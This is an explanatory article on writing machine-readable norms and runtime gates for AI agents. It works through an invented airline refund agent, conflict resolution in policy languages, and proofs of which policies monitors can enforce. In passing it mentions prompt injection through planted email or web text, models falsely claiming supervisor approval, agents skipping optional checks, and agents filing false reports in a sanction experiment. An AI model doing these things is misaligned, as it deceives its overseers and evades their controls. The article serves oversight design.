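# Machine-readable norms and runtime checks for AI agents: writing, enforcing, testing and auditing them

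## Norms, policies and the agent's reasoning cycle

Machine-readable norms are rules for a software agent's conduct, written in a form that a program can apply. A runtime check is a program that applies such rules while the agent works, usually just before an action takes effect. Organisations now need both because they let agents operate payment systems, booking systems and customer databases, while the rules for using those systems mostly exist as prose. Research on the problem began about thirty years ago with agents whose goals and plans a programmer wrote by hand. Most current work concerns agents that run on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text.

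In computer science, an agent is a computer system that acts on its own in some environment, such as an airport's radar feed or a company's email, to meet its designers' objectives. The designers set the objectives, and the agent chooses its actions without anyone approving each one. A rule about those actions therefore has to be given either to the agent or to something that sits between the agent and its environment.

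### An airline agent and its five norms

One invented example will serve throughout. An airline runs a customer-service agent that can look up bookings, pay refunds and send email, under five norms:

- N1: No refund above $200 unless a supervisor approved it.
- N2: At most $500 in refunds to one account per day.
- N3: Booking data goes only to the passenger or to staff.
- N4: No email may reveal health information without need.
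- N5: The passenger must be told of a refund within 24 hours.

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do under stated conditions. An agent can break a norm, unlike a physical limit. If the refund tool accepts any amount, the agent can pay $5,000 even though N1 forbids it. If the account behind the tool holds only $100, the airline doesn't need a norm to stop the payment.

An obligation is something an agent must do, a prohibition is something it must not do, and a permission is something it may do. N1 to N4 are prohibitions, and N1 has an exception. N5 is an obligation, which needs more parts. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends the Normative Programming Language, in which an obligation specifies the agent, the state it must bring about, a deadline, and a condition for the obligation to stay in force.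 The obligation ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive. N5 would come into force when the agent pays a refund and would end as unfulfilled 24 hours later if no message had gone out.

None of the five norms is a permission, though N1 seems to imply that the agent may pay $150 without asking anybody. Whether it may depends on how the system treats actions that the norms don't address. The language that Yan and colleagues use permits whatever no norm forbids. Security engineers tend to prefer the opposite convention, default deny, under which the system refuses whatever no rule permits. An airline that adopts this convention has to write the permission out.

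A policy is a set of norms in a form that a program can evaluate. The five sentences above are not yet a policy, because no program can work out from the words alone who counts as staff under N3, or what need would justify an email under N4. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, places policies between social or legal norms and software mechanisms. Usage varies by field. Researchers on multi-agent systems say "norm" for an obligation, prohibition or permission (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, 2022), while researchers on machine-readable web data say "policy" for almost any constraint on a system.

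### Two reasoning cycles

The older design is the BDI agent, which has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions play a part in practical reasoning that cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) turned the idea into a program loop. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are the outcomes it would like to bring about, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the courses of action it has committed to, and these must be consistent, as *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) notes.

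Suppose a passenger writes that her flight was cancelled and she wants her $300 back. A BDI version of the airline agent receives the message as an event and updates its beliefs to record that the booking exists, the flight never left and the fare was $300. It then generates options from its plan library, which a programmer wrote in advance. According to de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan's *BDI Agent Architectures*, each plan has a trigger that makes it relevant, a condition on the agent's beliefs that makes it applicable, and a series of steps. Paying the refund, asking a supervisor and offering a voucher might all match. The agent selects one plan, commits to it by adding it to its intentions, carries out the next step, and repeats the cycle.

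Committing to a plan saves an agent from wasting time by reconsidering everything at every step while conditions change. But an agent that never reconsiders will continue with plans that no longer make sense. Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, that kept to a landing sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could make its slot. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider. Commitment complicates compliance with norms because a plan that complied when the agent adopted it may stop complying partway through, for example if another refund to the same account has used up the daily limit in N2.

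A language-model agent runs a simpler loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model reads the prompt and writes a response, which may include some reasoning. The response either answers the user or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function. If it makes a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without making another tool call. In the $300 refund example, the model would read the airline's instructions and the passenger's message, reason briefly about what to do, call the booking lookup, read the result, and then perhaps call the refund tool with the amount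 set to 300.

| Stage | BDI agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take in information | Updates a store of beliefs | Harness adds messages and tool results to the prompt |
| Consider options | Finds plans in the library whose conditions hold | Model writes reasoning |
| Choose | Selects a plan and records it as an intention | Model writes a tool call, sometimes after a written plan |
| Act | Carries out the next step of the plan | Harness runs the tool |

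*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) draws the same parallel, matching beliefs to memory and world state, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to plans and tool calls. The parallel is useful but limited. A BDI agent's beliefs and plans are data structures that another program can inspect before the agent acts, whereas a language model's choice of action depends on its billions of numerical weights. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that telling a model a new fact does not permanently revise its beliefs. A fact, a norm or a supervisor's approval in the prompt affects the model only while it stays there. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so an approval from forty messages ago may survive only in summary.

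### Three places where a norm can act

A norm can act in the text the agent reads, in the procedure by which it chooses plans, or at a gate outside it.

Writing norms as plain text takes the least work. The airline pastes its five norms into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation, and relies on the model to follow them. According to *NOMOS* (2026), this is how companies deploy agents with payment and booking tools. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5 relied on the model's own compliance, while none of the academic proposals it reviewed did. Rules from end users usually rely on the model's compliance too, because only developers have access to the stricter mechanisms.

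An instruction in the prompt makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, it cannot stop a forbidden action that the model proposes anyway. An attacker can also plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read (prompt injection), and these compete with the airline's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that rest on the prompt alone "Pretty Please" policies. It still recommends, rightly, putting the rules in the prompt as guidance. An agent that has read N1 can ask the supervisor first instead of proposing the payment and being refused.

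Norms fit naturally into a BDI agent's choice of plans, because the programmer wrote the procedure for choosing and can change it. Some BDI agents discard a plan that would break a norm before they commit to it. A language model has no such procedure to edit. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), older definitions of norm-following agents assume that somebody designed the reasoning mechanism, but a researcher studying a language model may not know what mechanism is at work. Developers can come close to the BDI approach by having the model draft a plan and letting ordinary code decide whether to adopt it, as *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends. *Think Before You Act* (2026) instead builds the rules into the reasoning that precedes each action, which may well improve the model's choices but still leaves the judgement to the model.

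A gate is a component outside the agent that decides on each proposed action before it takes effect. In the language-model loop, it belongs after the model requests a tool call and before the harness runs it. The gate consults a policy engine, a program that evaluates the proposed action against the policy and returns a verdict. The gate in *NOMOS* relies only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims, and reaches a verdict in microseconds without calling a language model. If the airline's model writes that a supervisor has approved the $300, a gate of this kind ignores that claim and looks for the approval in the tool results and the user's messages.

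All this assumes that the agent cannot bypass the gate. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes checks that an agent chooses to call, and may skip, from checks that every action must pass, and accepts only the second kind as a guarantee. In practice, checks may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies to the agent's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other servers must supply their own guardrails. Messages need checks too. De Vos and colleagues cite a dispute that went to a Canadian tribunal after Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a refund, which contradicted company policy. A gate on the refund tool alone would not have stopped that message.

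### Preventing a violation or answering it afterwards

Researchers on norms distinguish regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from enforcement by sanction, which lets the agent break the norm but attaches consequences. A gate that blocks an unapproved $300 refund regiments N1. A nightly audit that finds such a refund and takes the refund tool away from the agent enforces N1 by sanction.

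*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tests sanctions on language-model agents that compete for rewards. The agents read the norms in their prompts and can report one another. In the simplest version, any agent reported by another is excluded and earns nothing from then on. This gives competitors a motive to make false reports, and the paper then looks for more robust mechanisms.

Ghoroghi (2026) points out in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that sanctions also work only as far as the agent values what the institution can take away. The airline's agent has little to lose if it begins every conversation afresh. A check between decision and action works "by causation rather than by convention", in Ghoroghi's phrase, because the forbidden command does not run. Ghoroghi adds that blocking a command does not guarantee the outcome the norm requires.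 If human clerks also pay refunds, the account may still receive more than $500 that day, even if the check stops every excessive payment the agent attempts.

Yan and colleagues give the usual reason for leaving violations possible, which is that regimentation limits the autonomy an agent sometimes needs. De Vos and colleagues imagine a researcher whose university requires the train for any trip under 700 kilometres. Her train is late, so she will miss the taxi she had planned to share with a colleague, and the taxi firm closes at eight. Her software assistant considers a flight and rejects it, partly because it would break the university's rule. It then judges that a later taxi would only slightly overstep the firm's opening hours, and telephones the firm to negotiate one. A gate that enforced the opening hours would have refused that booking, unless somebody had foreseen the case and written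 an exception.

The balance differs across the airline's norms. Money and personal data are hard to recover once sent, which favours prevention for N1, N2 and N3. N4 also guards against an irreversible disclosure, but a gate can prevent it only if something can judge what counts as need. N5 is violated when a message is not sent, so there is no action to block. The airline can send a reminder at hour 20 or detect the failure at hour 24.

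### How two lines of research met

*Institutional AI* (2026) traces the study of norms for software agents to 1995, when Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, constraints that a designer imposes on all agents to prevent coordination failures while leaving each agent free within those limits. Over the following decade this grew into the field of normative multi-agent systems, which treats norms as explicit objects that agents can represent, reason about and violate. The field produced electronic institutions, which *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) describes as software environments that divide interaction into scenes and fix what an agent may say in each. Access control developed separately, in operating systems and databases, to address the narrower question of whether a given user may perform a given operation on a given resource.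 Early policy languages for the web, such as KAoS, Rei and Protune, already handled access control together with privacy preferences and regulatory requirements. But as late as 2022, Kampik and colleagues found that industrial use of agent programming was still at a very early stage.

Language-model agents gave both fields the same problem, since they choose their actions in ways nobody programmed and hold tools that move real money. The security side produced systems such as Progent, which controls an agent's privileges call by call, and AgentSpec, a language for runtime rules; *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists these and several more. Other projects reuse access-control software such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar. On the norms side, De Vos and colleagues object that current agents can neither represent norms nor reason about them. Ghoroghi finds that recent work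 rebuilds parts of the older theory of norms without its results, and Bădică and colleagues warn of the same thing. Among the exceptions, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on the control of robots, takes the distinction between regimentation and sanction from the older literature. It assigns prevention to an admission gate and a policy checker, and the response to violations to a separate recovery manager.

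## Writing a norm in a form a machine can apply

A supervisor who reads N1 knows what to do about a $300 refund. Before a program can apply N1, someone has to specify who it binds, which action it forbids, what lifts the prohibition, and which norm takes precedence when N1 conflicts with another. The English sentence leaves some of these points open, and the airline has to settle them while writing the policy.

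### The parts of a norm

Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, call ADICO the most common format for describing norms. Crawford and Ostrom introduced it, and its letters stand for attributes (who the norm binds), deontic (must, must not or may), aim (what the norm requires, forbids or allows), condition (when it applies) and "or else" (what follows a breach). N1 and N5 come out like this:

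| Part | N1 | N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The customer-service agent | The customer-service agent |
| Deontic | Must not | Must |
| Aim | Pay a refund | Tell the passenger about the refund within 24 hours |
| Condition | The refund is above $200 and no supervisor approved it | The agent has paid a refund |
| Or else | Not stated | Not stated |

Filling in the table exposes gaps. The English version of N5 doesn't name who must tell the passenger, so the airline has to choose. Neither norm has an "or else". Winikoff and colleagues point out that an "or else" is usually a new norm with its own parts. If the agent must apologise for breaking N5, the airline also has to decide what happens if it doesn't apologise. The chain of norms ends at a penalty that somebody can impose whether or not the agent cooperates, such as withdrawing the refund tool.

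ADICO has no separate slot for a deadline, so the table puts it in the aim. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) gives each obligation a triggering action, a required action and a deadline. It offers two ways to define a violation. Under the first, the agent violates the obligation if the required action has not started by the deadline. Under the second, the action must have both started and finished by then. An email sent one minute before the deadline that arrives one minute late violates the obligation only under the second definition.

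An aim can be an action or a state of affairs. N1 forbids an action, which a program can match against a tool call. N2 reads more naturally as forbidding a state, namely an account with more than $500 in refunds on one day. To avoid a state, an agent has to foresee which actions would cause it, and common BDI platforms don't provide this look-ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead, so N2 would forbid any refund that takes the account's total for the day above $500. They acknowledge that the two versions differ in theory, but the rewritten one often works.

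### The life of an obligation

N5 is a template. Each refund creates a separate instance with its own passenger and deadline, so an agent that pays 300 refunds in a day takes on 300 obligations. *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) lists this separation of a norm from its instances among five requirements that no earlier work had met all at once.

Unlike a permission, which either exists or doesn't, an obligation changes state over time. *A Graphical Framework for the Category-Based Metamodel for Access Control and Obligations* (2021) classifies obligations as invalid, pending, fulfilled or violated. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) defines similar states by comparing a log of events with a start time and a deadline.

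Suppose the agent pays a refund at 10:00 on Monday. The payment activates an instance of N5 with a deadline of 10:00 on Tuesday, and the system starts a timer. If the log shows a message to the passenger before then, the instance is fulfilled and the timer stops. If the deadline passes without one, the instance is violated, and the system should alert a member of staff and trigger whatever "or else" the airline has written. If the passenger has asked for no further messages, the airline may waive the obligation. The system should then record a waiver, since nobody has broken the norm.

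Whether the agent violates the norm can depend on how the norm treats messages sent before or after this period. The agent might write "your refund will go out today" at 9:55, before it pays. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) calls an obligation preemptive if early performance counts. A late message is harder to classify. Akaichi and colleagues' formal definition treats an obligation as violated only if the log contains no performance at all, so a message at hour 26 would remove the violation. But their algorithm marks late performance as a violation, which suits N5 better.

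To detect a missing message, a system has to track the deadline for it. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a process engine that tracks deadlines for a government chatbot. Setting a deadline creates a pending activity called "Deadline expired", which the engine may not run early and must run as soon as it can, so the activity runs exactly when the deadline arrives. The airline could use a similar event to trigger its alert.

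The system also needs evidence that an obligation has been performed. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a mechanism that tracks commitments between agents through nine statuses. A commitment is discharged only when the party that delegated the task has verified the evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, the commitment stays open but does not count as a violation. Under such a rule, the airline's model could not discharge N5 by writing that it had informed the passenger, but a record from the email server might be sufficient evidence.

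### When two norms conflict

Suppose the airline writes its refund policy as four rules:

- **Small refunds:** permit refunds of up to $200.
- **Large refunds:** refuse refunds above $200.
- **Approved refunds:** permit a refund that a supervisor approved.
- **Daily limit:** refuse a refund that would take the account above $500 that day.

The large-refunds rule denies an approved $300 refund, but the approved-refunds rule permits it. XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, lets the policy writer choose how to resolve such conflicts. Under deny-overrides, one denial outweighs any number of permits. Permit-overrides does the reverse, and first-applicable uses the result of the first rule that matches. The writer could also rank the rules explicitly, or limit the large-refunds rule to refunds that no supervisor approved.

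The table applies each method to an approved $300 refund. The airline wants to pay it if the account has had no other refund that day. It wants to refuse it if the account has already received $400 in refunds that day, because N2 makes no exception for approved refunds.

| Method | No other refund today | $400 already paid today |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Refuse | Refuse |
| Permit-overrides | Pay | Pay |
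| First-applicable, with approved refunds at the top | Pay | Pay |
| First-applicable, with the daily limit at the top and approved refunds next | Pay | Refuse |
| Priority: daily limit over approved refunds over large refunds | Pay | Refuse |
| Exception written into the large-refunds rule, with deny-overrides | Pay | Refuse |

Deny-overrides is cautious, but it makes the supervisor's approval useless. Cedar has this behaviour built in, as Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) note in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, so a Cedar user has to put the exception in the condition. Permit-overrides is worse, because an approval meant for N1 also cancels N2. Ordering the rules can work, but a colleague who adds a rule at the top of the file may accidentally change verdicts.

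Writing the exception into the condition is the simplest solution for N1, but the refusal then depends on something being absent. OASIS warns about negative conditions such as a rule that grants access unless the person is a credit risk. If the credit record is unavailable, the rule may grant access to the wrong person. The airline has the same problem if its rule depends on a recorded "not approved" and the approval system is down. The four-rule policy would still refuse the refund, since no rule permits it, but a policy with a general permission to pay refunds would allow it.

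Explicit priorities keep the rules separate, which helps when different departments write them, but somebody has to rank every pair that can clash. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a logic in which an exception can be a "defeater", a rule that proves nothing itself but blocks opposing prohibitions. If the airline forgets to rank the daily limit above the approved-refunds rule, an approval blocks the daily limit too. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, allow conflicting norms to support several internally consistent sets of conclusions. They argue that a more sceptical approach would discard too many obligations. That may be right for an agent weighing its options, but a gate has to return one verdict.

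A policy can also require an action without permitting it. Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, rules this out by assuming that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but AOPL, a policy language that *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) builds on, does not. A default-deny gate can create the same conflict. N5 requires a message to the passenger, but the gate will block it unless the airline has also written a permission for that message.

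### Classes of things, and what counts as what

N4 covers health information, which in a booking system might include wheelchair requests, oxygen bookings and medical clearance forms. A policy that lists every type needs an edit whenever the airline adds one. The alternative is an ontology, a machine-readable description of classes and their relations. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a paediatric oncology record is a kind of health record, which is a kind of protected health information. One prohibition on reading protected health information then covers all of these, along with any subtype somebody adds later.

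They argue that a type missing from a list stays unprotected until somebody notices, but this is true only if a broader permission covers that type, such as "the agent may email any booking record". Without one, a default-deny gate refuses the unlisted type. Class rules also need data that is labelled with a type. A wheelchair request stored in a labelled field has such a label, but a sentence in an email saying "we were sorry to hear about your surgery" does not.

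Other terms, such as "staff" in N3, depend on the airline's own decisions. Whether a contractor is staff is not a fact about the world in the way that a fare is. Following John Searle, philosophers call a rule that settles such a question "constitutive" because it creates a new kind of fact. In *Reasoning About Constitutive Norms in BDI Agents*, Criado, Argente and colleagues write such a rule as a physical or "brute" fact that counts as an institutional fact in a given context. In one of their examples, a vehicle's speed counts as a driving offence when the vehicle is in a Spanish town and travelling above 50 km/h.

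The airline could write that anyone with an active entry in the personnel directory counts as staff, and that a supervisor's click in the approval tool counts as approval of the refund shown there. Context lets the same thing count differently under different norms. For example, a voucher might count as a refund for the daily limit in N2 but not for the notice in N5.

Counts-as rules let one prohibition cover many concrete acts. In an example from Criado and colleagues, cheating includes both looking at a book in an exam and looking at another player's cards. Counts-as rules also make verdicts easier to explain. Neufeld compares a ban on opening a certain file, which gives no reason, with a ban on violating patient privacy plus a rule that opening the file counts as a violation. But whoever edits the definitions can change what the agent may do without changing any prohibition. If the airline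 decides that contractors count as staff, N3 immediately lets the agent send them booking data.

### Rules for when a rule has failed

Suppose the airline adds to N5 that the agent must apologise if it misses the deadline. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when somebody has broken another duty. Such rules are common in law and business, but standard deontic logic handles them badly. Roderick Chisholm set out the problem in 1963.

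The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version about a broken promise, and the same steps apply to N5. Let O(p) mean that p ought to be the case, let t mean that the agent tells the passenger in time, and let a mean that it apologises for being late.

1. O(t): the agent ought to tell the passenger in time.
2. O(t → ¬a): it ought to be that if the agent tells the passenger in time, it does not apologise.
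3. ¬t → O(a): if the agent does not tell the passenger in time, it ought to apologise.
4. ¬t: the agent did not tell the passenger in time.

All four statements seem compatible, but the policy is inconsistent in standard deontic logic. Statements 1 and 2 together imply O(¬a), meaning the agent ought not to apologise, while statements 3 and 4 imply O(a), meaning it ought to. Standard deontic logic has an axiom against contradictory obligations. Dropping the axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the two obligations then imply that everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

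Another possible repair is to rewrite statement 3 as O(¬t → a). This avoids the contradiction, but the new statement follows from O(t) alone, and so does O(¬t → anything). The airline's policy would also imply that the agent ought to cancel the passenger's booking if the message is late.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains what goes wrong. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where nobody breaks any rule. No ideal world contains a late message, so none contains an apology for one. The logic needs to rank a late message with an apology above one without.

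Timing resolves the problem for N5, because the duty to tell the passenger in time ends before the duty to apologise begins. This doesn't help when both duties apply at the same moment. For example, an airline might require that no email reveal health information unnecessarily, and that any email that does so be encrypted. Neufeld cites the best-known case of this kind, in which a person ought not to murder but, if he does, ought to murder gently.

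Defeasible rules avoid the contradiction. A defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless another rule or fact defeats it, and in the version Neufeld uses, it applies only when its condition can be proved. The rule against apologising has the condition that the agent told the passenger in time. The agent did not, so the rule does not apply. The program concludes that the agent ought to have told the passenger, failed to do so, and ought to apologise.

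When two applicable rules clash, the program tries to reject each rule that opposes the conclusion, either because the rule's condition fails or because a stronger rule overrides it. Computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the policy. SPINdle, a program for this logic, handles thousands of rules in under three seconds. Many other logics that can express contrary-to-duty rules are much slower, and few have working software.

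Whichever logic it uses, the airline still has to decide whether an apology makes up for a late message. If it does, an agent that is always late and always apologises complies with the policy. Otherwise, each late message is still a violation, and the apology only limits the damage.

Many policies do not raise this problem. *PolicyKG* (2026) uses standard deontic logic to formalise an institution's rules, such as "Students must register before classes begin", and its audit found the logic sufficient for that collection. The airline could use the same logic for N1 to N4 as they stand, but would have problems once it started writing remedies.

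### AgenticRei

AgenticRei, the system that Joshi and colleagues presented in June 2026, combines most of these features in a gate for language-model agents. It uses Rei, an early policy language for the web, and has four modalities: permission, prohibition, obligation and dispensation, which waives an obligation. The gate represents each tool call or inter-agent message as a subject, an action and a resource, and a policy engine evaluates these together with any credentials sent with the request. The engine returns permit, prohibit or default deny, and treats any internal error as a denial.

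Their most complete example resembles the airline's case. A payments agent may not make high-value payments on its own. A second rule permits these payments if the agent presents an approval from a treasury authority named in the policy, and an explicit priority ranks this permission above the prohibition. The permission carries an obligation to file a report with the US financial-crime authorities. A dispensation waives the report for exempt customers, and another priority ranks the dispensation above the obligation. N1 would fit the same pattern with a supervisor in place of the treasury, and N5 would be an obligation attached to the refund permission.

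When the engine permits an action that carries an obligation, the gate adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result, where the model will read it. An obligation manager registers the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent doesn't fulfill it. The system therefore guarantees that it issues and tracks the obligation, but not that the agent fulfills it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and give no figures for how often models fulfill such obligations.

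In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, including any lookup of obligations. The query took less than one millisecond, and communication between programs took most of the rest. At that rate, an agent that made 20 tool calls to settle a refund would wait less than a fifth of a second for the checks. The engine is this fast partly because it works out the class relations when it loads the policy.

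The prototype is less complete than the language. It checks the name of a credential's issuer but not yet a cryptographic signature, so it cannot establish that an approval is genuine. In the payments example, the 15-day deadline for the report appears only in a comment. The component that extracts the action also labels a payment as high-value before the engine evaluates it, so an airline that copied the example would have N1's $200 threshold in program code, outside the policy its managers review.

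XACML has an obligation element for actions that the gate must perform along with a decision, so Joshi and colleagues' claim that XACML, Cedar and Rego (the language of Open Policy Agent) cover only permissions and prohibitions is too strong for XACML. A conforming gate must deny access unless it understands and can carry out every obligation attached to the policy. OASIS has published a method that uses these obligations to enforce separation of duties, the principle that one person should not control every step of a sensitive task. XACML also resolves conflicts through its combining algorithms, although it does not rank individual rules by name.

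The same paper makes a narrower criticism that is correct, which is that XACML's obligations are instructions to the gate and have no life cycle. The standard doesn't define any particular obligations, so the policy writer and the gate's builder have to agree on what they mean. The policy engine also receives no report of whether the gate carried them out. A reply on the XACML users' mailing list, *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), explains that if the gate cannot comply, it behaves as though the engine had refused, but the engine's decision is still a permit and the engine cannot detect the failure.

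For N5, XACML's approach may be better. The gate could send a standard email itself as part of paying the refund, so the email would not depend on the model. But a broken email server would then stop refunds that passengers are entitled to. AgenticRei would pay the refund and monitor the deadline, which makes more sense for duties that nobody can complete immediately, such as a report due in 15 days.

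## Deciding which norms a runtime check can enforce

The airline can now state N1 to N5 precisely, but a gate may still be unable to enforce a precise norm. A gate can check what the agent has done and what it proposes to do next, but not what it will do later. It can block an action but cannot make the agent perform one. Computer scientists have worked out the consequences of these limits, so the airline can often tell whether a gate will work for a norm before anyone builds it.

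### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. If a program violates a safety property, the violation is evident after a finite number of actions, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

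The proof relies on the limits of what a monitor can observe. A monitor observes one execution at a time, so the policy must judge each execution on its own. It cannot observe future actions, so it must stop the program if the actions so far are unacceptable, even if later actions would have put things right, because the program might halt before taking them. If it rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite time. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

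N1 is a safety property because the agent violates it as soon as it pays $300 without approval. A safety property can also depend on what the program did earlier. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops any program that tries to send a message from that state.

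A runtime check cannot enforce some ordinary-looking policies because compliance cannot be judged from a single execution. Whether the agent has leaked information about a booking depends on what it would have written if the booking had been different, which one execution cannot show. N3 is therefore unenforceable if it means that nobody else may learn anything about a booking. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. Such a rule, for example a ban on sending after reading, protects at least as well but also blocks harmless actions.

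### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can hold back a doubtful series of actions, report to the program that they have happened, and release them all once the series proves acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

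Edit automata can enforce what the paper calls infinite renewal properties. An infinite sequence satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property. So are some rules that a program may break for a while and then satisfy, such as a requirement to run an audit eventually if the program takes any action.

The technique works only for actions that the monitor can fake. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Actions whose effect depends on when they happen cause similar trouble. The airline's refund tool might return a transaction number that the agent has to quote to the passenger, and the gate would not have that number until it had issued the refund.

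### What a gate on tool calls can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) extended this theory to gates on tool-using agents. The gate can allow an action, block it or substitute another. After a block, the agent carries on and may propose something else. Allowed actions cannot be undone. The central theorem also assumes that the gate gets exact answers to a fixed set of factual questions, such as whether a supervisor approved a refund.

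A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a compliant series of proposals. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that blocks everything is sound.

Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a nonempty policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's state is enough to recognise the policy's acceptable histories. A policy is nonempty if at least one endless action sequence complies with it. It is a safety property if every endless action sequence that violates it begins with a finite series of actions that no continuation can make compliant. An acceptable history is a finite action sequence that can still be continued into an endless one that complies.

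N2 illustrates the condition on the gate's state, because enforcing it requires memory of earlier refunds. N2 caps the total refunded to an account in a day at $500. A gate that looks at each refund in isolation would let through ten refunds of $100. A gate that keeps a daily total for each account can add the proposed refund to it and refuse the refund if the sum exceeds $500.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate. If the policy is a safety property and some automaton recognises its acceptable histories, the gate runs that automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would move the automaton into a rejecting state. The gate is sound because an agent can violate a safety property only by producing an unacceptable history, which the gate prevents. It is transparent because every history within a compliant sequence is acceptable.

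For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence x violates the policy, although every finite beginning of x can be continued into a compliant sequence. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time. At each step, some compliant sequence has the same history and the same next action, and transparency requires the gate to allow that action. The gate receives the same input in both sequences, so it allows the action in x as well. It therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness.

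The gate's state must also be sufficient to recognise the acceptable histories, because the gate itself can be used to test for them. The test feeds the gate a finite series of proposals and rejects the series as soon as the gate blocks or alters a proposal. Transparency guarantees that the test accepts every acceptable history, and soundness guarantees that it rejects all others.

Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce policies that are not safety properties, even if it can choose randomly or substitute one action for another. Substitution can still make refusals less disruptive, for example if the gate replaces an excessive refund with a smaller one.

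The norm "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, so no gate can enforce it. An agent that pays and never confirms violates the norm, but the violation is not certain at any finite point, because a confirmation could still come later. The gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks the compliant sequence "pay, confirm", so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

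An edit automaton can enforce this norm if it can hold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then release both. This assumes that one confirmation covers all earlier payments. Ligatti and colleagues consider a similar rule, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Edit automata can enforce that rule for one resource but not for two or more, because the program can always open one before closing another, so there may never be a point when all are closed. Refunds that each need their own confirmation can overlap in the same way.

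The airline could reverse the order instead. "No payment unless the agent has already sent the notice" is a safety property, because the violation would occur at the payment. But passengers would then hear about refunds that might still fail.

### Why a deadline does not let the gate force an action

The 24-hour deadline makes N5 a safety property, because if the agent has sent no message by then, the violation is complete and permanent. A gate still cannot enforce it. Schneider noticed the same problem with a rule limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce that rule because time keeps passing after it stops the program. It could enforce the rule if the limit were set in program steps, since stopping the program would also stop the count.

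*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this observation into the theory. It separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A policy is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the monitor can prevent. One example policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks, the history still complies, because the delivery could come before the next tick. A fourth tick without a delivery violates the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

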